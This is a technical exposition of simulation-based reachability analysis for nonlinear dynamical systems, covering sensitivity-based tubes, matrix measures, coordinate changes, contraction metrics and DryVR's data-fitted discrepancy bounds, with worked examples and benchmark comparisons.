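For x' = x² from x = 1, with state 2 and sensitivity 4 at t = 0.5, the estimated top of the tube is 2 + 4δ. The true top is the end of the trajectory that starts at 1 + δ:

| Ball radius δ | Estimated top | True top | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.444 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.211 | 0.011 |

The estimate is too low because trajectories that start higher also spread faster, and s(t) measures the spread only at the centre. At the bottom of the tube, the estimate overstates the spread. With δ = 0.2, the estimated endpoint is 1.2, while the lowest trajectory ends at 1.333.

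Suppose every state from 2.9 upwards is unsafe and the system starts between 0.8 and 1.2. The verification loop simulates from 1.0, computes an estimated tube that reaches up to 2.8, and reports "safe" after one run. Yet every start above about 1.184 ends in the unsafe set. Refinement never corrects the mistake, because the loop splits only inconclusive balls and has already marked this one safe.

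As a precaution, Donzé and Maler have the user set a maximum ball size, and the loop accepts nothing until every ball is within that limit. A limit of 0.1 catches the error here. The upper ball, centred on 1.1, has an estimated top of 2.938, so the loop splits it and then finds a counterexample. If the unsafe states begin at 2.95 instead, the loop accepts the same ball, although its true top is still 3.0. A smaller limit narrows the range of thresholds at which this can happen, but the user cannot tell from s(t) alone how small the limit must be.

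M is the missing number, and it can grow quickly. At t = 0.8, the trajectory that starts at 1 has reached 5, and its sensitivity is 25. With δ = 0.1, the estimated upper end is 7.5 and the true one is 9.17, so the shortfall has grown from 0.044 at t = 0.5 to 1.67.

Donzé and Maler faced this problem when they tried to show that each of two nonlinear oscillator circuits stays in a certain set of states forever. It is enough to show that, after some time, all trajectories return to states already reached. Methods that advance a whole set of states step by step struggle here because errors accumulate. The sensitivity matrix relates deviations at time t directly to deviations at the start, so the estimated tube stays narrow if the matrix's norm stays near 1, as it does for one of these circuits. They used balls of radius 0.001 and treated an error of order 0.001² as negligible. That is plausible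 for circuits whose trajectories neither spread nor contract much, but without a value for M it remains a judgement.

### Bounding the sensitivity over the whole initial set

One fix is to bound s(t) for every allowed start instead of evaluating it at the centre. In *Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity*, Meyer, Coogan and Arcak (2018) take a box of initial states and assume that each entry of the sensitivity matrix lies within a given interval for all starts in the box. From these intervals they derive a box that contains every state reachable at a chosen time T.

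The easy case is when no entry of the sensitivity matrix changes sign over the initial box. If an entry is never negative, raising that starting variable cannot lower the corresponding final variable, so the extremes of each final variable lie at two opposite corners of the initial box. The signs of the entries alone determine which corners these are. Simulating from them, at most 2n in all, gives the smallest box that contains the reachable states at time T. For x' = x², the sensitivity is always positive, so runs from 0.8 and 1.2 give the exact interval, 1.333 to 3.0.

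The corner rule can fail when an entry of the sensitivity matrix can take either sign. For example, suppose the output is a thrown ball's range and the uncertain start is its launch angle, between 30 and 60 degrees. Both ends give 0.866 of the maximum range, which occurs at 45 degrees. In units of that maximum, the sensitivity falls from 1 to −1 per radian across the interval. Meyer and colleagues add a slope steep enough to make the function monotone, apply the corner rule, and then correct for the added slope. Here, adding 1 per radian makes the function non-decreasing. The interval is 0.524 radians wide, so the range lies between 0.866 − 0.524 = 0.342 and 0.866 + 0.524 = 1.390. These bounds are valid but loose, and splitting the interval at 45 degrees tightens them. The sensitivity does not change sign within either half, so the corner rule gives the exact bounds, 0.866 and 1.

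Each box is valid at only one time. To show that a system avoids an unsafe set throughout, the verifier must repeat the calculation at a series of times and account for the times in between.

The theorem is only as reliable as its intervals. Interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, can provide them. It needs a region that trajectories never leave and bounds on J over that region. For x' = x², if all states stay between 0.8 and 3 until t = 0.5, then J = 2x lies between 1.6 and 6, and the sensitivity at t = 0.5 lies between e^0.8 and e^3, or 2.23 and 20.1. The true range is 2.78 to 6.25. These intervals are guaranteed to contain the true sensitivity, but they are often very wide, and in larger systems they can be too wide to determine its sign.

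The other source of bounds on the sensitivity matrix is sampling. Meyer and colleagues compute s(T) from several starts and take the smallest and largest value of each entry. An optimiser then searches for a start whose sensitivity falls outside these intervals. If it finds one, they widen the intervals and search again. The final intervals are usually close to the true ones, but they aren't guaranteed to cover every start, because the optimiser may get stuck in a local minimum and miss one whose sensitivity falls outside them. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the same point about sampled growth estimates in general.

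In a model of traffic on three road links, no entry of the sensitivity matrix changed sign with sampled intervals, and the final box had 1.7 times the volume of the reachable set. With interval arithmetic, the box had 5.1 times the volume of the reachable set. On a network of 11 links, interval arithmetic gave a box 68 times as large as sampling did, but its intervals took 0.54 seconds to compute, while the sampled intervals took almost 15 minutes. The sampling grid had two values for each of 12 uncertain quantities, which gave 4,096 starting points, and each additional quantity doubles that number.

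Interval arithmetic failed on a satellite followed for one 92-minute orbit. The method sums a series that needs more terms for longer time spans, and this orbit needed at least 88,883. Sampling took just over a minute, and the resulting box appeared to contain all of 10,000 random test trajectories. This is good evidence that the box is correct, but it isn't proof, just as random simulations can't prove that a system is safe.

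### Bounding the second-order sensitivity

Sampled sensitivities become trustworthy if one can limit how much s(t) changes between samples. Meyer and Arcak (2019), in *Interval Reachability Analysis using Second-Order Sensitivity*, do this with the second-order sensitivity, the derivative of s(t) with respect to the start. For a system with one variable, call it q(t). Differentiating the sensitivity equation once more gives

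q' = Jq + J₂s², with q(0) = 0,

where J₂ is the derivative of J with respect to the state. With more variables the equation has the same form but larger arrays.

Their method first uses interval arithmetic to bound s over the whole time span, then uses that bound to bound q at the final time. Next, it computes s from a few sampled starting points. Every other starting point lies within some distance r of a sample, so its sensitivity differs from the sampled one by at most r times the bound on q. Widening the sampled range by this amount gives an interval that must contain every sensitivity, and the method then applies the corner rule to that interval.

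For x' = x² at t = 0.5, with starts between 0.8 and 1.2, q is at most 15.625. A single sample at 1.0 gives s = 4, and no start is more than 0.2 from it. Every sensitivity is therefore within 15.625 × 0.2 = 3.125 of 4, so between 0.875 and 7.125. Since all the sensitivities are positive, the runs from 0.8 and 1.2 provably bound the state at t = 0.5 for every start between them.

A bound on q also corrects the original tube directly. By Taylor's theorem, the error of the estimate is at most half the bound on q times δ², so M can be half the bound, which is 7.8125 for this ball. The corrected top is 2.8 + 7.8125 × 0.04 = 3.11, above the true 3.0. These figures use the exact maximum of q, which is available only because the equation has a formula for its solution. Interval arithmetic would give a larger bound, and the user would need more samples or smaller balls to compensate.

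Meyer and Arcak compared the three ways of bounding s on a unicycle model with six variables, of which two describe position, one describes heading, and three are constant but unknown disturbances. Sampling with an optimiser gave the narrowest intervals, but even after two rounds of widening, some of 500 random test starts had sensitivities outside them. A "safe" verdict based on those intervals would therefore not have been proven. The second-order method with one sample gave intervals about as wide as those from plain interval arithmetic, and with 64 or 729 samples it gave a tighter final box. With 64 samples it took about 5 seconds in total, while sampling with an optimiser took 7.

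The corner rule keeps its guarantee with sampled sensitivities only if the user widens them by a proven bound on how they vary. More samples then tighten the intervals, whereas without the widening they only make an error less likely. The theorem assumes that each sampled sensitivity is exact, although an ordinary solver computes it with some error. The user also needs the equations of motion to bound the first and second derivatives of f over a region that trajectories never leave.

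## Guaranteed bounds from the equations of motion

The sensitivity matrix describes how far nearby trajectories have spread by time t, while the Jacobian of the equations of motion describes how fast they are spreading at each moment. If one can prove an upper limit on this rate throughout the region where the trajectories move, integrating that limit over time gives an upper bound on the distance between them. This holds for nonlinear systems as well as linear ones.

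### The matrix measure

Suppose the difference d between two trajectories obeys the linear equation d' = Ad. After a very short time h it is approximately (I + hA)d, so its length has changed by at most the factor ‖I + hA‖. The matrix measure of A, which many authors call the logarithmic norm, is the growth rate that this factor implies:

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h, as h shrinks to zero from above.

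For x' = −x, the matrix is the number −1. Since ‖1 − h‖ = 1 − h for small h > 0, its measure is −1, whereas the Lipschitz constant is 1.

The measure depends on how one measures distance. Fan (2016), in *Automatic Simulation-Driven Reachability Using Matrix Measures*, lists the formulas for three common norms:

- For ordinary (Euclidean) distance, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A, which is (A + Aᵀ)/2.
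- For the largest difference in any coordinate, take each row, add its diagonal entry (with its sign) to the absolute values of its other entries, and pick the largest total.
- For the sum of the coordinate differences, do the same with columns.

Only the symmetric part matters for ordinary distance because the rest of the matrix turns a vector without changing its length.

In every norm, the measure μ(A) is at most ‖A‖, so it never gives a worse rate than the Lipschitz constant. The measure is also at least as large as the real part of every eigenvalue of A. Changing the norm therefore cannot lower the rate below the largest of these real parts, which is the long-run growth rate of the linear system.

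### From the Jacobian to a bound on distance

For a nonlinear system, let d(t) = ξ(y,t) − ξ(x,t), and suppose both trajectories stay in a convex region S, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. By the mean value theorem, the difference between f at two states is the average of the Jacobian along the line between them, multiplied by the difference between the states. So d' = A(t)d, where A(t) is that average. The squared length of d then changes at the rate

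(‖d‖²)' = 2dᵀd' = dᵀ(A + Aᵀ)d.

If the symmetric part of the Jacobian has no eigenvalue above b anywhere in S, neither does the symmetric part of its average, and the right-hand side is at most 2b‖d‖². So ‖d‖² grows by at most a factor of e^(2bt), and taking square roots gives

‖ξ(x,t) − ξ(y,t)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖e^(bt).

The region S has to be convex because the average is taken over states on the line segments between the two trajectories, and these states may not lie on either trajectory. The same bound holds in any other norm if the Jacobian's matrix measure for that norm is at most b throughout S.

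The rate b can be negative, in which case the tube narrows over time. For x' = −x the bound is e^(−t), which is exact. In one of Fan and Mitra's experiments with the robot arm, a single tube covered an initial set of diameter 0.1 and narrowed to a diameter of 0.0015 after 10 seconds.

For the braking car from the cruise-control problem, ignoring drag, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is 0.551. Over 5 seconds, the bound multiplies distances by 15.8, so it allows a starting difference of 10 metres to grow to about 158 metres. The Lipschitz bound allowed more than 700 kilometres, while the true difference is 10.5 metres. Most of the remaining excess comes from measuring metres, metres per second and metres per second squared on the same scale.

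### Computing the rate one step at a time

To find b, one needs a region that contains the trajectories, but where the trajectories go is the very thing in question. A region large enough for the whole run would also include states with very different Jacobians, and b would have to cover the worst of them. Fan and Mitra deal with both problems by working in short time steps. Suppose that at the start of a step of length τ, every trajectory in the tube is within Δ of the simulated one. Leaving out the solver's error, the step works as follows:

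1. By the Lipschitz bound, no trajectory gets further than Δe^(Lτ) from the simulated one during the step. Take the convex hull of the simulated piece and widen it by this distance. The result is a convex region S that contains every trajectory for the whole step.
2. Compute the Jacobian J at the centre of S, and the largest eigenvalue λ of its symmetric part.
3. Bound how much each entry of J + Jᵀ can change between the centre and any other state in S. Let e be the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes. A standard theorem on symmetric matrices guarantees that such a change moves no eigenvalue by more than e, so b = λ + e/2 is a valid rate for all of S.
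4. Replace Δ with Δe^(bτ) and start the next step.

For x' = x² with starts between 0.8 and 1.2, all trajectories stay between 0.8 and 3 up to t = 0.5. The Jacobian 2x is at most 6 in that range, so L = 6. In a first step of length 0.1, the simulation from 1.0 moves to 1.111. By the Lipschitz bound, the other trajectories stay within 0.2 × e^0.6 = 0.364 of it, so S runs from 0.636 to 1.476. The Jacobian is 2.111 at the centre of S and differs from that by at most 0.840 elsewhere in S, which gives b = 2.951. The new radius is 0.2 × e^0.295 = 0.269. The true radius is 0.253, and the estimate from the sensitivity matrix would have been 0.247, which is too small.

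Shorter steps tighten the tube. At t = 0.5, its top is as follows:

| Method | Top of the tube |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound alone | 6.02 |
| Five steps of 0.1 | 4.16 |
| Ten steps of 0.05 | 3.66 |
| Limit for very short steps | 3.33 |
| True value | 3.00 |

The gap between 3.33 and 3.00 remains because b is the highest rate anywhere in the region, while the actual separation depends on the average rate between two trajectories. Smaller balls reduce this gap too. In the limit of short steps, reducing the ball's radius from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the final radius from 1.33 to 0.5, because the smaller tube stays away from the states where trajectories separate fastest.

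The algorithm computes the region S from only L and the old radius, then the rate b from only S, and then the new radius from only b and the old radius. The procedure is therefore not circular, even though it uses one bound on the trajectories to derive another. The Lipschitz bound is loose, but the algorithm uses it only to locate the trajectories during one short step. For the car, whose Lipschitz constant is 2.24, the bound widens the region by about 2.3% over a step of 0.01 seconds, and this widening does not carry over to the next step.

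The argument needs a valid L. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere, and the value 6 relied on knowing that the trajectories stay below 3. Without such knowledge, one can guess a region, compute L for it, and check that S lies strictly inside the region. A trajectory would have to leave S before it could leave the region, and it can't leave S while L still applies.

The algorithm produces a discrepancy function made of exponential pieces, with one rate for each step. The function is valid only for trajectories that start in the ball for which it was computed, but the verifier uses it only there. Fan and Mitra prove that the verification loop remains sound and relatively complete with these local functions. An extra term extends the functions to systems with uncertain inputs.

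### An oscillator and a change of coordinates

The weakness of ordinary distance shows up in a system as simple as x₁' = 3x₂, x₂' = −x₁. Its trajectories go round and round on ellipses, since x₁² + 3x₂² never changes. The difference between two trajectories obeys the same equations, so it also stays on an ellipse and can never grow large. The Jacobian and its symmetric part are

J = [0 3; −1 0] and (J + Jᵀ)/2 = [0 1; 1 0],

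where a semicolon separates the rows. The symmetric part has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so b = 1 and the bound grows as e^t. After 10 seconds it allows the distance to have grown by a factor of 22,026. Shorter steps don't help, because the Jacobian is the same everywhere and b = 1 is already its exact measure.

Setting y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = √3·x₂ rescales the second coordinate. The equations become y₁' = √3·y₂ and y₂' = −√3·y₁, which describe a pure rotation. The symmetric part of the new Jacobian is zero, so b = 0, and the distance between two trajectories stays constant in the new coordinates. The new distance between two points is at least the ordinary distance and at most √3 times it, so the ordinary distance between two trajectories never exceeds √3 times its starting value. No smaller constant would work, because a difference of 1 in x₂ becomes a difference of √3 in x₁ a quarter of a cycle later.

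The factor √3 is the price of the change. For a general change of coordinates y = Px, the price is the condition number of P, ‖P‖·‖P⁻¹‖, which is the ratio between the most and the least that P can stretch a vector. The bound becomes

‖ξ(x,t) − ξ(y,t)‖ ≤ ‖P‖·‖P⁻¹‖·‖x − y‖e^(bt),

where b now comes from the transformed Jacobian PJP⁻¹. A verifier that keeps the same P throughout pays this price once. If it changes coordinates ten times and each change costs √3, the total is a factor of 243, which can outweigh what it gains from a lower rate. Fan and Mitra therefore keep each P for several steps. They choose it so that PJP⁻¹ is in real Jordan form, which splits the Jacobian into small blocks, one for each real eigenvalue or oscillating pair. The rate at that state is then close to the largest real part of any eigenvalue, the lowest that any norm allows. *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems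 with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (2026) uses a similar transformation to separate the oscillating parts of a power system from the rest, then bounds the oscillating parts with norm balls and the others with intervals.

Measuring the initial set directly in the new coordinates avoids the looser bound that comes from converting an ordinary ball. For the car, the distance between two states can be defined as the largest of three numbers: the difference in position divided by 100, the difference in speed, and the difference in acceleration times 100. Two initial states that differ by 10 metres and 0.1 metres per second, with the same acceleration, are then 0.1 apart. The row formula gives a rate of 0.01, so after 5 seconds the distance is at most 0.1 × e^0.05 = 0.1051. The difference in position is therefore at most 10.51 metres, compared with the true 10.5. The condition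 number of this rescaling, 10,000, does not enter the calculation.

### Results on benchmark systems

Fan and Mitra tested their algorithm with and without the coordinate change against two other verification tools. Flow* encloses the reachable set with polynomials and error intervals, and HyCreate pushes the faces of boxes outwards. All the systems were safe, the time bound was 10 seconds, and each tool had 30 minutes:

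| System | State variables | Simulations, with / without change | Seconds, with / without change | Flow* (seconds) | HyCreate (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 9 / 61 | 0.38 / 2.01 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| Brusselator (chemical reaction) | 2 | 21 / 85 | 1.01 / 2.79 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 5 / 61 | 0.35 / 1.97 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Lorenz attractor | 3 | 570 / 3,105 | 14.0 / 72.0 | 53.4 | timed out |
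| Robot arm | 4 | 81 / 1,159 | 4.7 / 47.9 | 169 | over 300 |
| Coupled Van der Pol | 4 | 41 / 1,353 | 2.2 / 54.2 | 93 | 49.8 |
| Sinusoidal tracking | 6 | 185 / 753 | 13.2 / 97.0 | 258 | over 300 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 7 | 321 / timed out | 20.8 / timed out | timed out | timed out |
| Helicopter (linear) | 28 | 585 / timed out | 67.7 / timed out | timed out | timed out |

With the coordinate change, the algorithm was the fastest on every system. Without it, HyCreate was faster on two systems and Flow* on one, so much of the advantage comes from the choice of coordinates. Extending the time bound for the aircraft to 100 seconds required longer simulations but no more of them, and verification took 196 seconds. The size of the initial set had a far greater effect on the number of simulations. In another test on the aircraft, a set of diameter 20 needed one simulation, a set of diameter 40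 needed 257, and a set of diameter 50 needed 24,001.

The comparison with Flow* and HyCreate favours Fan and Mitra's program in some ways. Those two tools needed only the differential equations, while Fan and Mitra's program also needed a formula for the Jacobian, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a function that finds the largest change in each entry of the Jacobian over a region. An error in any of these additional inputs could make a "safe" verdict false. Flow* and HyCreate could also handle hybrid systems, which switch between several sets of equations, but Fan and Mitra's program could not.

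The result for the Lorenz attractor is also weaker than it looks. The system is chaotic, so neighbouring trajectories diverge, and a change of coordinates can't remove that divergence. The 570 simulations may have proved safety with very wide tubes, because the unsafe states were those with x above 10,000, whereas x stays within about 20 of zero with the usual parameters.

### Bisimulation functions and contraction metrics

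The quantity that stays constant for the oscillator, V(x,y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + 3(x₂ − y₂)²), is a bisimulation function. A bisimulation function assigns each pair of states a number that is never smaller than the distance between them and never increases as both states move along their trajectories. If V(x,y) also shrinks to zero as y approaches x, it can serve as the discrepancy function. Girard and Pappas used an approximate form of bisimulation in *Verification Using Simulation*.

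An incremental Lyapunov function must meet a stronger condition, which is that it decreases towards zero along every pair of trajectories, so it exists only if all trajectories converge. Fan and Mitra point out that it can serve as a discrepancy function when it exists. The equation x' = −x has an incremental Lyapunov function. The oscillator has only a bisimulation function, and x' = x has neither, since its trajectories separate without limit. A bound of the form e^(bt) covers all three systems, because verification up to a fixed time T does not require b to be negative.

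A contraction metric lets the measure of distance vary from state to state. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, defines it as a positive definite matrix M(x) that gives a tiny displacement v at the state x the squared length vᵀM(x)v. The displacement shrinks at a rate of at least λ if

JᵀM + MJ + M' + 2λM

has no positive eigenvalue, where M' is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. The distance between two states is then the length of the shortest path between them, measured with M. As the system moves, every small piece of that path shrinks, so the distance between the two trajectories shrinks too.

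For x' = x², the metric M(x) = 1/x⁴ makes the expression zero with λ = 0, so distances never change. The distance between x and y in this metric is |1/x − 1/y|. A simulation from 0.96 can cover the starts from 0.8 to 1.2, because its reciprocal lies midway between theirs. At t = 0.5, the tube runs exactly from 4/3 to 3, whereas the step-by-step bound could not bring the upper end below 3.33. No constant rescaling could give this improvement, because in one dimension a constant factor cancels out of the rate.

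The metric is hard to find. This metric comes from the solution formula, which is rarely available. Duggirala and colleagues proposed heuristics for some polynomial systems. A constant M is easier to find and check. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that one can verify the contraction condition over whole intervals of states and parameters.

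### Searching for the best ellipsoid

With a constant M, the states within a given distance of the simulation form an ellipsoid, which can be long in one direction and thin in another. Fan, Kapinski and colleagues (2016), in *Locally Optimal Reach Set Over-approximation for Nonlinear Systems*, automate the search for M. For each time step they enclose the trajectories in a coarse region, as before, and compute an interval for each entry of the Jacobian over that region. They then look for the smallest b for which some M satisfies

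AᵀM + MA ≤ 2bM for every matrix A within those intervals,

where "≤" means that the left side minus the right side has no positive eigenvalue. This condition guarantees that distances measured with M grow by at most e^(bt).

There are infinitely many such matrices A, but it is enough to check the corner matrices, in which every entry is at one end of its interval. Every other matrix is a weighted average of these, so if the inequality holds for the corner matrices, it holds for all of them. For a fixed b, finding M is then a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices with conditions on their eigenvalues, for which efficient solvers exist. The algorithm tries different values of b to find the lowest one that works. Any M and b that satisfy the inequality give a valid bound, so the solver doesn't have to find the best M.

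If k entries of the Jacobian vary, there are 2^k corner matrices. A system with seven variables could have 49 varying entries, which would give more than 500 trillion corner matrices. For larger systems, Fan and colleagues therefore solve the problem only for the matrix at the centre of the intervals and add an error term to b to cover the other matrices in the intervals.

They compare the methods on the system v' = (v² + w²)/2, w' = −v, for v between −2 and −1 and w between 2 and 3:

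| Method | Rate b |
|---|---|
| Ordinary distance, with the perturbation bound | 1.0178 |
| Best ellipsoid for the centre matrix, plus the error term | 0.3081 |
| Best ellipsoid for all corner matrices | −0.3 |

For ordinary distance, the rate's exact maximum over this region is 0.618, so the perturbation bound accounts for 0.4 of the first figure. The rest of the improvement comes from the shape of the ellipsoid, which shows that trajectories in this region converge. But v increases by at least 2.5 per time unit, so every trajectory leaves the region within 0.4 time units, and the algorithm then needs a new rate for the next region.

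A new region may also need a new ellipsoid, which must contain the old one, and the space between them widens the tube. The algorithm therefore keeps the old M as long as it still achieves the previous rate. If one M gives a negative rate everywhere, the excess width of the tube shrinks to zero over time. The earlier algorithm does not guarantee this, even for systems whose trajectories all converge.

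Fan and colleagues tested the method with a validated solver, which the 2015 experiments lacked. They measured the volume of each tube at the final time as a multiple of the volume of the initial set. Five of their eleven systems show the range of outcomes:

| System | State variables | Best ellipsoids: volume (seconds) | Flow*: volume (seconds) | 2015 algorithm: volume (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
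| Van der Pol | 2 | 0.00046 (0.75) | 0.00016 (1.66) | 0.0023 (0.23) |
| Engine control | 4 | 0.77 (4.77) | 1,886 (267) | 192 (1.88) |
| Saturation | 6 | 1.83 (2.74) | 1.16 (5,245) | 8.1 × 10⁹ (0.55) |
| Laub-Loomis (molecular network) | 7 | 6.44 (7.12) | 0.88 (355) | 6.6 × 10⁴³ (1.78) |
| Helicopter | 28 | 0.55 (4.31) | 6.0 × 10³⁹ (288) | 1.3 × 10⁶³ (0.17) |

The 2015 algorithm is usually the fastest, but on several systems its tubes are too wide to prove anything without a lot of splitting. The ellipsoids took far less time to compute than Flow*'s sets on the larger systems, and on the engine and the helicopter they were also much tighter. On the molecular network, Flow*'s set had about a seventh of the ellipsoid's volume. In seven dimensions, that means the ellipsoid was only about a third wider in each direction, which may be acceptable given that it was computed fifty times faster. The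 volumes are only roughly comparable, because Flow*'s sets were boxes.

"Locally optimal" means that the rate is optimal for one step, not that the tube is the smallest possible. Fan tested the method on a linear system with two variables, x₁' = −0.1x₁ + x₂ and x₂' = −0.1x₂, whose exact reachable set is easy to compute. The tube's cross-section had 29 times the area of the exact set after 10 seconds and about 1,600 times the area after 50 seconds. The sensitivity matrix would have given the exact set for this system.

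### Norms that change along the trajectory

The exact reachable set of a linear system turns and stretches continuously, and a norm that stays fixed for a whole step can't follow it. In *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*, Harapanahalli and Coogan let the norm change at every moment. They describe the cross-section of the tube as a "normotope", the set of states x with

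‖α(x − c)‖ ≤ r,

where c is the simulated state, α is a matrix that sets the shape, and r is the radius. For a linear system x' = A(t)x, letting α change at the rate −αA(t) keeps r constant and gives the exact reachable set, provided the initial set is itself a normotope.

For a nonlinear system, they let α change at any chosen rate U and prove that the tube remains valid if r grows at the rate

r' = r · max μ(Uα⁻¹ + αMα⁻¹),

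where the maximum runs over finitely many corner matrices M that bound the behaviour of f around the simulated state. If U = 0, the norm stays fixed and the formula reduces to the earlier methods. If U = −αJ, where J is the Jacobian at the simulated state, the shape follows the linear part of the motion and only the nonlinear part makes r grow.

Every choice of U gives a valid tube, so an optimiser can search for a U that gives a smaller one. At each iteration, the algorithm computes a tube, works backwards from its final volume to find how changing U would reduce that volume, and adjusts U. A user can stop the algorithm after any iteration that reaches the final time and still have a valid tube.

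Harapanahalli and Coogan applied it to the robot arm with an initial set 2.5 times as wide as the largest in an earlier comparison, which made its volume 39 times as large. The first tubes grew too large before the final time of 10 seconds. A tube reached that time after five iterations, and all 20 iterations took 7.5 seconds to run. On the Van der Pol oscillator, following the linear part alone could not produce a tube that lasted the full 7 seconds. The optimiser found one that did after 1,500 iterations, which took 23.8 seconds to run. It allowed extra width early on to make the tube narrower later, which a method that chooses the best norm for each step separately can't do.

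These are only two examples, and Harapanahalli and Coogan don't compare their final volumes with those of other tools. Their optimiser minimises the volume at the final time, but proving that the system avoids an unsafe set requires a narrow tube wherever the trajectory passes near that set. They computed the tubes with Euler's method at a fixed step of 0.01 and didn't bound its error. The theorem's guarantee applies to the exact solution of the equations for c, α and r, so a strict proof would also need a validated solver for them.

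## Learning the bound from a black-box simulator

The methods of the last section need the equations of motion, which many industrial models don't have in a usable form. A car model may combine differential equations, block diagrams, hand-made look-up tables and program code. An engineer can run it from any starting state but can't write down its Jacobian. In *DRYVR*, Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) treat such a model as a black-box simulator and estimate the discrepancy function from the trajectories it returns. The DryVR tool then builds tubes and splits the initial set much as before. Its "safe" verdicts are reliable only if the estimate is a true upper bound.

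### Fitting a line above the data

DryVR looks for a bound of the form

‖ξ(x,t) − ξ(y,t)‖ ≤ K e^(γt) ‖x − y‖,

with two unknown constants, K and γ. Dividing by the initial distance and taking logarithms gives

ln(‖ξ(x,t) − ξ(y,t)‖ / ‖x − y‖) ≤ γt + ln K.

The left side is the logarithm of the growth factor, which is the distance at time t divided by the distance at the start. The right side, plotted against time, is a straight line with slope γ and intercept ln K. Every pair of simulated trajectories gives one point on this plot for each sampled time, and the bound holds for the sample if no point lies above the line. Each point imposes a linear inequality on γ and ln K, so a linear program can find such a line. Of these lines, DryVR chooses one with the lowest height at the time bound, γT + ln K.

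A small fit with invented data shows the steps. Three runs of a system with one state variable give these states:

| Run | Start | State at t = 1 | State at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| B | 1.1 | 2.16 | 3.15 |
| C | 1.3 | 2.40 | 3.51 |

The three pairs have these growth factors:

| Pair | Initial distance | Factor at t = 1 | Factor at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
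| B and C | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.7 |

The highest points on the plot are ln 1.6 = 0.470 at t = 1 and ln 1.8 = 0.588 at t = 2. The line through both has slope 0.118 and equals 0.352 at t = 0, so the fitted bound is 1.42 e^(0.118t) times the initial distance.

The height at T alone does not determine this line, because every line through 0.588 at t = 2 with a slope of 0.118 or less is equally low there. One of them has slope −1 and K = 13.3, which would make the tube about nine times wider than necessary at the start. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, an overview by Fan and colleagues, gives a different objective, the area under K e^(γt) from 0 to T. On the invented data, minimizing this area selects the line with slope 0.118.

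A new run can easily violate the fitted bound. Suppose a fourth run starts at 1.2 and reaches 3.35 at t = 2. Its distance from run B doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the bound allows growth only by a factor of 1.8. With one state variable, a pair's growth factor is the average sensitivity over the starting points between them. Unless the sensitivity is constant, some closer pair between B and C must therefore have a factor above 1.8. The largest factor in a sample is at most the true maximum, and usually less.

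DryVR can also divide the time up to T into intervals and fit a separate rate to the growth within each one. This piecewise bound multiplies the growth allowed in successive intervals. DryVR makes each interval as long as possible while keeping its rate below 2, because higher rates gave very wide tubes. On the invented data, with K = 1 and two intervals of length 1, the largest growth factor is 1.6 in the first interval, from A and B, and 0.36/0.24 = 1.5 in the second, from B and C. The piecewise bound is tighter at the start, where it allows a factor of 1 instead of 1.42. But at t = 2 it allows 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 instead of 1.8, because it combines the worst growth of two different pairs. Fan and colleagues found the piecewise version more precise for an engine controller and about equally good on their other benchmarks.

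Their piecewise formula includes the constant K only once, which is a problem if K is greater than 1. Chaining the inequalities for the intervals multiplies the bound by K once per interval. With K = 1.5 and three intervals, this gives a factor of 1.5³ = 3.375 in front of the exponential terms, not 1.5. Setting K to 1, as in the example, avoids the problem.

### How well the fitted bounds did

Fan and colleagues tested the fit on dozens of modes, many of them from driving manoeuvres. A mode is a regime with its own dynamics, such as cruising or braking. For each mode, they fitted a bound to traces from random starts, simulated 1,000 fresh traces, and checked the bound for every pair of fresh traces at every time point. The bound was correct at 96% of the points with more than 10 training traces, and at over 99.9% with more than 20.

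Those are good results for so few simulations, but the percentages are measured over individual points, and a tube fails if a trajectory leaves it even once. If each trace had 1,000 time points, a bound could fail once for every pair and still be correct at 99.9% of the points. The failures may well have been concentrated in a few pairs, but the percentages do not show whether they were. The share of pairs for which the bound holds at every time would be a more useful measure for verification.

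### How many simulations the guarantee needs

DryVR comes with a theorem about the fitted line. If the user independently draws at least (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) points, then with probability at least 1 − δ, less than a fraction ε of all possible points lies above the line. Here δ is a probability, no longer the radius of a ball. For ε = δ = 0.01, the user needs 461 points.

To prove this, suppose that more than a fraction ε of all points lies above the fitted line. The sample contains none of these points, since the line is above every sampled point. The probability that k independent draws all miss such a region is at most (1 − ε)^k ≤ e^(−εk) ≤ δ.

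This calculation is valid for a region chosen before the draw, but the fitted line, and therefore the region above it, depends on the sample. Each of the many possible lines has a small chance of having no sampled points above it by luck, and the fitting procedure selects a line with that property. A valid proof has to account for this selection.

The points are not independent either. Neighbouring points on one trajectory are nearly identical, and pairs that share a trajectory are also related. Twenty traces with 1,000 time points each form 190 pairs and 190,000 points on the plot, but they come from only 20 independent starts.

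A theorem by Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, fixes both faults. It applies to convex optimisation problems with d unknowns and a very large, possibly infinite, set of constraints. One draws N constraints independently and solves the problem with only those. The probability that the solution violates more than a fraction ε of all the constraints is at most the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The bound depends on d because at most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution. Campi and Garatti also prove that the bound is exact when the solution always depends on exactly d constraints, so no tighter bound can hold for all such problems.

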